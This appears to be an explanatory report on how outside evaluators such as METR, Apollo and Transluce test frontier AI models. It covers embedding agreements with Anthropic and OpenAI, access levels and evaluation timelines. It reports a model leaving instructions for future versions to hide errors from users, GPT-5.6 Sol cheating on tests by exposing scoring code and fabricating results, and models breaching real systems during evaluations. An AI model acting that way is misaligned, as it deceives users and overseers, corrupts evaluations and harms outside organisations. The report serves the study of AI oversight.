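After the tip in May, METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone. Anyone testing an unreleased model would have had to wait. If that happened during a three-week testing window, evaluators would lose time even though the attackers took nothing. A leak could do more damage, because developers might stop sharing their models.

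METR then hired a security lead and planned to add a full-time security engineer. It bought more help from Calif, separated its public website from its internal systems, added spending alerts and began reviewing any application that a researcher wanted to make public. Maintaining all of this takes staff time, and the work increases with every researcher who opens accounts and writes small programs. Most of these changes came after the incidents, when METR already had at least 30 people.

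METR's staff list from November has about one person in operations for every 3.6 technical staff. That ratio shouldn't be a target, because METR may count its infrastructure engineers as technical and operations also covers ordinary office work. Before each hire, it is more useful to check whether somebody has time to set up the newcomer's access, watch for misuse and remove the access when the project ends.

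### Finding more people, and how long it takes

Employers can immediately enlarge the pool of candidates by asking for fewer skills in each person. In 2026, METR was hiring mainly for a group that runs and improves its existing evaluations. It wanted people who were good at software engineering and carrying out research more than scientists who design new studies. This opens the job to many experienced engineers who have never worked on AI safety, and gives researchers more time to design tests. AI systems might also take over some tasks, though probably not test design yet.

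Subcontractors suit work that comes in bursts. A team might need a virologist for three weeks before a release and not again for two months. In December 2023, METR offered a bounty for ideas, specifications and tested versions of difficult tasks, which let it use specialists it couldn't employ. Contract work can also lead to a job, and METR reported in June 2026 that it had made some contractors permanent. But contractors take what they have learned with them when they leave, and a developer may have to approve each one before giving them access to an unreleased model.

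Secondments, in which one organisation temporarily lends staff to another, can let experienced evaluators produce findings at an unfamiliar company within a month. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done similar work alone at Anthropic in March, also in three weeks. Secondments don't add anyone to the field, however, and METR's staff aren't available for its other work while they are at a developer or helping the European AI Office under contract.

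Hiring new people takes longer. METR's advertisement for an infrastructure engineer, posted on 24 March, was still open on 9 June, 11 weeks later. Its advertisement for technical staff had been open for 13 weeks by then, although it covered several posts and METR may have filled some of them. Candidates usually go through some combination of a coding test, take-home work, interviews and a trial of about two days in the office. METR pays for the trial, and keeping it short helps people who already have jobs. An older METR listing describes an ideal trial of one to four weeks, which few of them could manage.

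Suppose a team takes 11 weeks to find a recruit, who then has to work four weeks' notice in their old job. For the first 12 weeks on the team, the recruit works at half speed and takes up one day a week of an experienced colleague's time. The recruit adds six person-weeks of work and the colleague loses 2.4, so 27 weeks after advertising the post the team has gained 3.6 person-weeks. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would have launched about eight models in that time. The notice and training figures are assumptions, but a manager who starts recruiting when a release is announced will almost certainly be too late to use the new person on it.

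Training programmes are slower still, though they are the only one of these remedies that adds new specialists to the field. They work best where trainees can be useful early. A new graduate could begin by running fixed tests and recording departures from the specification, then learn elicitation beside someone who is good at it. The number of trainees is limited by the number of experienced people willing to teach, who are also needed for audits. A team with three elicitation specialists might manage one or two trainees at a time without slowing its current work much.

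Accreditation can help a developer or regulator tell a competent firm from an incompetent one, and it gives accountants and security testers a known way into the field, but it doesn't train anyone. Requiring years of experience with frontier models would mostly protect the few existing firms. A certificate may also cover less than its readers assume. METR held a SOC 2 Type I certification, a common assurance for companies that store other people's data. Type I assesses whether security controls are suitably designed at one point in time, while Type II also examines how they work over a period of months. The server in the March theft belonged to a researcher and was outside METR's own systems. An accreditation scheme for AI auditors would need to include observing people at work, much as METR does when it hires them.

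## Placing outside evaluators inside a developer

The evaluators METR and Redwood Research lent to OpenAI stayed for three weeks. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host outside evaluators for longer. These embedded evaluators work inside the developer, with continuing access to some of its staff and internal systems, but another organisation employs them.

### What changes when evaluators work inside

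In an ordinary test, evaluators might request the model, then a version without safeguards, then the reasoning behind one odd answer. Someone at the developer has to approve and fulfil each request, and a slow reply can use up days of a short testing window. Embedded evaluators arrange most of their access at the start. When they find something odd later, they can open the log or ask the engineer who ran the job.

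Embedded evaluators can also follow a model through training. METR argued in January 2025 that testing just before release is not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public gets it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes a problem that late testing could miss. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors from users.

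An evaluator with access only to the finished model might catch it hiding an error but would struggle to learn why. Apollo Research's team at OpenAI will have training records, including the model's written reasoning and its rewards where these are available. The team will also be able to question checkpoints, the copies of the model that OpenAI saves during training. It could ask a series of checkpoints the same question to find roughly when the concealment began, then look at which behaviour was earning rewards at that point. This would give OpenAI a specific problem to fix.

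Embedding helps less with checks that need little inside information, such as a fixed set of hacking tasks, which runs just as well through a remote interface. Embedding also requires secrecy. According to Clubic, METR's six embedded staff at Anthropic work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers with other projects at Anthropic cannot see their work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but the six can't easily ask other METR staff for help or hand over work to them when they are busy.

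### The terms of an embedding agreement

Scope comes first, because it determines which questions the evaluators may pursue. METR can report on risk levels, incidents and company practices at Anthropic. OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed claims about particular models and periods. A narrow scope makes it easy to tell afterwards which questions the evaluators answered, but it can prevent them from investigating when the records for one model point to a problem in another that the agreement doesn't cover. The agreement should therefore state who can approve a wider scope and how quickly they must reply.

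Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment. At OpenAI, Apollo may talk only to employees the company has selected and authorised, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who thinks a manager ignored a warning may not want the company to know that they contacted the evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

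METR has roughly the same access to documents and tools at Anthropic as the company's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak the architecture, but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify doing so. OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for security, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it is technically impractical, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will find that promise hard to check, since it won't see what OpenAI withholds. A list of every refused request, with the reason, would at least show any pattern in the refusals.

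Before these agreements, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now offers outside evaluators three levels of access. Evaluators at the first level conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the second see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information. The third level, which only METR has, adds employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it considers the redactions excessive.

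According to Apollo's announcement, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety check, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule guards against rumour, but it also gives OpenAI some control over findings about everyday practice, for which conversations are often the best evidence.

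The agreement between a developer and an outside evaluator needs only a short clause on money if the evaluator takes no payment from the developer, as is the case with METR. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially, yet it is paying Accenture directly for the first phase of their work together. It thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay.

### The 2026 arrangements compared

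The table draws on Clubic and NDTV for Anthropic's terms and on thezvi's quotations from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements. Cells are blank where these accounts give no detail.

| Evaluator and host | People | Duration | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | From October 2026 | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | No veto; redactions in narrow, agreed categories |
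| Accenture, through Faculty, at Anthropic | | Announced in September 2026 | Red-teaming, alignment evaluations and tests of safeguards | More limited than METR's for now |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | | | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still under discussion | |
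| Transluce at OpenAI | | About 6 weeks, with about 8 more intended in early 2027 | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | | | Monitoring and debugging training runs by examining the model's internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

Goodfire's role is closer to contract research than to an audit. Its specialists in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. Their help may prevent more harm than a critical report would, but it doesn't give outsiders an independent judgement of the company.

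METR's work at OpenAI is limited to a single training run, but METR can set its own priorities within that run. It can search samples of the run's records, design experiments and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests. In 2027, it should also learn how the test results affect release decisions, which would bring it closer to checking OpenAI's practices.

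Apollo's six people will supply about 104 person-weeks over four months if they all work full time. That is more than four times the 24 person-weeks that the example workload allows for all the checks on a major release. They will spend that time on four related claims about subversion. Apollo should therefore be able to examine that risk in unusual depth, but the arrangement adds nothing to coverage of biology or information security.

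### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's separate study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving is an early example of what long access can produce. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that the study began well before the embedding programme.

Anthropic had set its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at two years of progress in one year. When its models reached that threshold, it planned to have much stronger protection against theft and to monitor its own AI development closely. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models had not reached the threshold.

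From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied data on training and computing, scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. They measured progress with an index that combines many benchmark results into one score, and compared how fast Anthropic's best scores rose before and after October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's own report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, which an outside team could not have tested.

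METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration. It estimated that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. In informal polls, staff using the newest internal model reported working up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

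Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently. Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually gives a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he puts the speed-up at about 1.4. METR had repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and almost every version still came out near 2. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores were only the part of the analysis that Anthropic had left unredacted, and not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Outsiders can weigh Ord's argument but not Shlegeris's reply, because the reply depends on evidence they haven't seen.

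Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR could say that information had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the German version at uncutnews.ch, shows that METR used this right in detail, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the information would help other developers go faster and so worsen the danger METR was describing. This argument has some force, but a company can use it to justify keeping almost anything about its research secret.

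The access still changed what the public knows. Anthropic's August report said progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2", and Rodriguez writes that METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The public statement was correct, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic later stated in a stock-market filing that it had crossed its threshold, based on its current speed and what it expected from its next models.

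The length of the project also mattered. METR's view of what might slow Anthropic down, such as a shortage of data or computing power, changed several times as METR received more detailed information. METR could have ended a three-week visit with one of its earlier views. Even after 11 weeks, it had little confidence in its conclusion that nothing would hold back progress in the next year.

METR's embedded team has better written terms, because Anthropic can redact only certain categories of information. But Anthropic regards details of training and computing as trade secrets, so a future report may leave out much the same evidence.

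### OpenAI's pledge of employee-like access

In September, Sam Altman said independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". In an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the November agreements fall well short of this. No evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four groups appear to be allowed to talk to employees. According to thezvi, the projects are also short, and none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

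METR had also proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and wanted to analyse internal incidents, but the agreed scope was smaller, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. Analysing incidents would have been useful. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI that same month, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 cases that showed a "loss of control".

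OpenAI says it is sharing some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and can request a formal statement about something they learned informally. OpenAI says that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Apollo called its project an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Even thezvi, who thinks the pledge has not been met, welcomes the choice of evaluators and considers their investigations valuable.

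The pledge, read literally, remains unmet. An ordinary employee doesn't need permission to talk to most colleagues, and OpenAI's defence is mainly about what it will do later. How much this harms the evaluations depends on what they examine. Apollo can learn a good deal about training incentives from code, rewards and checkpoints without reading anyone's messages. A team investigating whether managers overruled a safety warning would need to read those messages and talk to people the managers had not chosen.

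### Three disputed dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

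Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, but he denies sharing any. A letter from the three dismissed researchers says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

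OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement reproduced in The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what their letter discussed, and denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It did not say what information they had mishandled. Without that detail or the investigation file, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

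Whichever account is correct, the dismissals could discourage OpenAI's staff from talking to evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three warned of this effect on their former colleagues. An employee who sees a METR contact escorted out of the building may decide it is safest to give evaluators short answers. A developer can reduce this fear by putting in writing what staff may share, naming someone who can quickly decide doubtful cases, and promising not to punish honest mistakes. OpenAI says it already forgives mistakes made in good faith.

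The three also feared that OpenAI would use their departure as a reason to pull back from METR. That had not happened by November, when METR was among the four organisations that signed agreements.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so the examiners work on site, where they can notice dangerous behaviour early. The US nuclear regulator similarly keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant.

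Federal rules require the owner of a nuclear plant to give resident inspectors office space and the same immediate, unfettered access as regular employees. The inspectors watch the control room, walk around the plant and read its records, while specialists visit to examine areas such as radiation protection. A resident can normally stay at one site for no more than seven years, so that inspectors don't grow loyal to the plant. Agency staff may not own shares in the companies the agency regulates. The agency can fine an owner or order a reactor to shut down.

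Large banks have far more examiners. In 2012 one regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had about 65 at JPMorgan Chase. The regulator generally reassigns the lead examiner at a large bank after about five years. Federal law allows its examiners to look into all of a bank's affairs and makes it a crime to obstruct them. The regulator can also order a bank to stop an unsafe practice.

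METR has six people and none of these powers. Anthropic invited them and can presumably decline to renew the arrangement. But METR can tell the public if it finds a serious problem, whereas bank examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential. It then depends on customers, investors or politicians to react.

Legal powers have not always kept examiners independent. After the financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. Staff told him in 2009 that colleagues deferred too readily to the banks they supervised, and one reported seeing this start within three weeks of arriving. These interviews are good evidence that the problem existed, but not of how often it changed a decision.

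Regulators can also be lenient toward a company when they work off site. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. They found the damage during a shutdown that the nuclear regulator had allowed the plant to postpone. The agency's inspector general concluded that it had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money. Officials away from the plant made that decision, so rotating the resident inspectors more often would not have helped.

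METR has described milder pressures on its own work. It wrote its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) with several companies' cooperation, and says that it contested relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A careful auditor might also leave out a weak claim, but an evaluator who needs to be invited back has an extra reason to let small disputes go. METR stood by its conclusions but admitted that these choices had affected the report.

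Regular rotation would guard against some of this, but it is harder in AI than in banking because an evaluator who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI takes knowledge of Anthropic's secrets to a competitor. METR could instead rotate people between embedded work and research that involves no developer, if it has enough staff to replace them.

### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He thinks they would spend most of their time reading internal reviews, incident reports and test results, and would miss whatever they had no time to reach. Krell audits large computer systems, but he gives no figures to support his opinion.

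Six people working 46 weeks a year supply 276 person-weeks. The example workload for one developer takes 240, or about 340 with a new set of tests and one person on continuous monitoring. If each evaluator spends two days a week reading and in meetings, about 166 person-weeks remain. That is enough for the six major releases in the example and most of the two organisational reviews, but leaves no time for the twelve minor releases. Krell is therefore right about an audit of the whole company, at least on these invented figures.

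METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration took four researchers 11 weeks, or about 44 person-weeks. At that rate, a team of six with 166 person-weeks a year could still do three or four similarly difficult studies, if it did little else.

A bigger team of evaluators can still miss what matters. In 2012, JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on trades at a London office, despite the 65 examiners assigned to the bank. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the bank had left important data about that portfolio out of its regular reports, and that the examiners had failed to notice the gap or follow up on warning signs. The examiners depended on the bank to show them where to look. Evaluators at an AI company can reduce that dependence by checking the developer's list of training runs against its computing records.

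Krell suggests increasing the number of evaluators as models become more capable. The number of training runs and internal uses may be a better guide, since these produce the records evaluators have to read. More organisations can also share the work. SecureBio is already reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, which leaves METR's team free for other subjects.

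The team can read a random sample of the records that remain. Suppose a developer has 100 incident reports and its staff handled ten of the incidents badly. A team that reads 20 reports chosen at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If staff mishandled only one incident, the chance of finding it is 20%. A small team can therefore detect frequent mishandling fairly reliably, but it would probably miss a single serious mistake unless an employee told it where to look.

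## The steps of one evaluation and the time each takes

Outside evaluators must finish their work within a testing window, the time between their first access to the model and the decision their result should inform. METR published summaries of two such evaluations in 2026, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It had ten working days with Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Its summary for GPT-5.6 Sol gives neither the length of the window nor the number of staff. For comparison, Kinniment and colleagues list eleven contributors to METR's November report on public models, which had no release date to meet.

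| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How capable is the model at software and AI research? | Would the model dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and had AI already done so during its development? |
| Time with the model | Not given | 10 working days |
| Access | Finished model, version without the usual safeguards, raw chain of thought, set-up guide, answers to a questionnaire | Remote interface |
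| Tests | METR's time-horizon suite | Five tasks, including a contest in training a small language model quickly |
| Left undone | A robust time horizon; a full check of alignment | Compliance with Anthropic's policy thresholds; alignment |

An evaluation starts with an agreement and ends with a report. In between, the evaluators sometimes wait for people, machines or the developer, so extra staff shorten only some of the steps.

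### Agreement and access

The evaluator's managers and lawyers negotiate the access agreement with the developer's legal, security and research staff. They settle which versions of the model the evaluator gets, for how long, and what the evaluator may publish. Hiring more testers doesn't speed up these talks, but standard terms can. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends following emerging standards such as AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, so that both sides spend less time negotiating.

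An evaluator can avoid the negotiation by waiting until a model is public, but the results then come too late to affect the release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, and METR produced three of them, on DeepSeek and Qwen models, without the developers' involvement.

After the agreement, the developer's engineers set up accounts and prepare any special versions of the model. This can be delayed if they are busy with the launch or the model isn't finished. Only the developer can shorten this step, for example by appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation, as Charnock and colleagues suggest. The evaluator can gain time by asking for an earlier version, but the model may then change so much that the results no longer apply to the version customers receive.

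### How much access, and for how long

Charnock and colleagues divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they get. They combine these into three Access Levels (ALs), which, unlike Brundage and colleagues' Assurance Levels, describe only what an evaluator receives.

| Level | Model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
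| AL1, black-box | Outputs, chain of thought, snapshots from training, a version without safety training, filters on or off | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data, how well filters work, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box | AL1, plus further training on the evaluator's data and the probability of each word the model might produce | AL1, plus detailed test methods and the settings used in the product | At least 20 working days | Significant jumps in ability |
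| AL3, white-box | AL2, plus the activity inside the network and full access to the filters | AL2, plus full internal test reports and detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 working days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

METR had ten days with Opus 5.5, half the minimum under this standard. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol counts as grey-box under a broader definition that includes any view of the chain of thought, but Charnock and colleagues would call it black-box.

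The three kinds of access affect one another. An evaluator with one week can't make much use of a thousand pages of internal test reports. A tester who sees only outputs has to ask the same question many times and count the answers to learn how often the model gets it right. For short answers, word probabilities can save time by giving a more precise estimate from fewer attempts. Even with those probabilities, a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) is very hard to find without looking inside the model.

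The levels come from published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. Charnock and colleagues match them to the EU Code of Practice, which they acknowledge is open to interpretation. They consider AL2 within developers' reach today. Their reasoning about time assumes a fixed number of evaluators, so a longer window always means more hours of expert work. This leaves open how much a larger team could do in a shorter window.

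### A secure place to run the test

The evaluator's engineers and security staff build the test environment, an isolated set of computers where the model can use tools without reaching real systems. They also connect the model to its harness, the software that passes its commands to those tools. Incompatible software often delays this work, though the developer can help by explaining its own set-up. OpenAI, for example, gave METR a guide to Codex, its harness for programming. A second engineer can also help, and the team can do most of the work before the window opens.

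Isolation became much more important in the summer of 2026. Besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One model had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities, as it explained in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and later resumed them with new safeguards.

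A halt like this stops every outside team, whatever its size. Evaluators can still write new tasks while they wait, but they can't learn anything about the current model's hacking ability.

Safer hacking tests also take longer to prepare. Before each test, engineers need to confirm that the test computers have no route to the internet and that every target belongs to the test. They also need to test the alarm and the switch that stops a run, and someone has to be on call while the model works overnight. Suppose these checks take two engineers two days, and the developer then takes a day to approve the set-up. That adds four person-days and puts three more days on the schedule. A third engineer might shorten the checks but not the wait for approval.

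Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter isolation and monitoring help but don't solve the problem, because it is hard to contain a system much smarter than the people who built the container. For now, this is a reason to recheck the environment for each new model, even if the last one stayed inside it.

### Choosing tests and bringing out ability

Subject experts and the research lead choose the tests, usually from existing ones. This is harder when the existing tests have become too easy. Axios reported in July 2026 that many leading models score highly on routine hacking tests (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Amin Karbasi of the technology company Cisco warned that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the test.

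Harder tests can be expensive. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that a client wanted a version of a popular hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy information about such flaws. Each would cost $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet, which seems reckless after a summer of real break-ins. More experts could prepare more tasks, but they could not do so in the two weeks before a release.

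Elicitation specialists then work through practice tasks, changing the prompt or the tools after each failure. Each attempt builds on the last, so the work is hard to divide. Two specialists can explore different approaches at once, but ten would probably repeat one another's work. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build new software around the model or repeat failed tests. They may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

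### Runs, rate limits and computing costs

The runs are mostly automated, while an engineer watches for crashes. If the evaluators want N attempts of h hours each and the developer lets them run c attempts at once, the runs take about N × h / c hours. For example, 100 tasks with six attempts each make 600 attempts. At four hours per attempt and 25 at once, they take 96 hours, or four days.

According to Axios, researchers often share a single access point with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit, so they can't finish large or thorough evaluations before release. If an equally busy team shared the access point in this example, the runs would take eight days instead of four. The developer could shorten them by raising the limit, but extra staff wouldn't help.

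An evaluation also takes at least as long as its longest task. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had 18 models work on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to find faster ways to train a small language model. Some of its 153 runs lasted eight days on eight H200s, which are powerful AI processors, for a total of 1,536 processor-hours each. Prime Intellect notes that OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol on a version of the contest used one processor for less than a day. The shorter test is much easier to fit into a limited evaluation period, but it can't show whether a model keeps making progress after several days. It is also unclear how well either test's results apply to real AI research, since Prime Intellect doubts that methods from the contest would necessarily work in larger training runs.

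Axios reports that rising computing costs make some security tests too expensive to build. Even if a developer lets an evaluator use its model for free, the evaluator may still have to pay for the computers on which the model carries out its tasks.

### Reading what the model did

Reviewers read transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during each attempt. They look for broken tasks, refusals and cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In its early submissions during one attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another attempt, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

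The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, the length of task it could complete half the time, therefore depended on how reviewers scored the attempts in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
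| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | |

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the model look too weak, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out removed all the results for several long tasks that METR needed for a precise estimate.

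It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research, and would not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI itself supplied. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) quotes the company's system card as acknowledging that the model sometimes cheated and fabricated research results.

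The extra reading can take a lot of time. Suppose 5% of the 600 attempts in the earlier example look suspicious, and two people each spend half an hour on every one. They need 30 hours in total, or five person-days if a reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day. If the model cheats more and 20% look suspicious, they need 20 person-days. Adding reviewers shortens this step considerably, because they can read different transcripts at the same time. Software can also help with the sorting.

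Reading can't repair a test the model exploited. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks influences how often models cheat, so a team might get cleaner results by rewriting the instructions and repeating the runs. That would mean going back several steps, and a short window may not leave enough time.

### From a score to a published report

The project lead and a statistician interpret the results, with help from subject experts. Interpretation takes longer when the scores conflict or the question concerns more than the model itself. A few more reviewers may catch mistakes, but a large group can take longer to agree.

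For Opus 5.5, METR had to answer one question about the model and another about the company. Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* reports that METR found moderate gains over Claude Fable 5.1, but that on long tasks the model showed weaknesses a human specialist would probably avoid. METR thought the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research. Ten days of tests through a remote interface can support that kind of conclusion reasonably well.

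The results of METR's September evaluation are weak evidence about whether AI had already sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 system card that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace because of AI, and that outside testing was consistent with this. Six weeks later, METR published an 11-week study of internal data, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two findings don't contradict each other outright, because METR had called the September evaluation preliminary and the longer study also covered newer models. More days with Opus 5.5 alone would not have given METR the company records it needed.

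Some safety questions can't be answered within a testing window. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI was willing to share incidents, which somewhat reassured METR that OpenAI would notice something worse. But a future model that seemed better behaved might only have learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to check for this in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

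The developer's technical staff then check the draft for factual errors, and its lawyers and security staff check it for confidential information. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the GPT-5.6 Sol post only for confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review, though OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on private information. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final text.

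Redaction takes longest when the evidence is secret. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. The evaluators have to negotiate such descriptions with someone at the developer who has the authority to approve them. If that person is busy with the launch, adding people to the audit team won't shorten the wait.

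Document reviews go through much the same checks. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of the company's February risk report. Each revision of a document adds to the reading. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it assessed a version dated 11 February, received a revised one on 3 March and published its reviews of both on 12 March, five weeks after the model's launch.

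An editor then prepares the final text. The team can save time by drafting the description of its methods during the runs, but it has to wait for the results before writing the findings.

### Windows from months to days

The Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. One of them said that some dangerous abilities became apparent only after two months, about four times as long as METR later had with Opus 5.5. Some testers of OpenAI's o3 model got less than a week. OpenAI said that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process.

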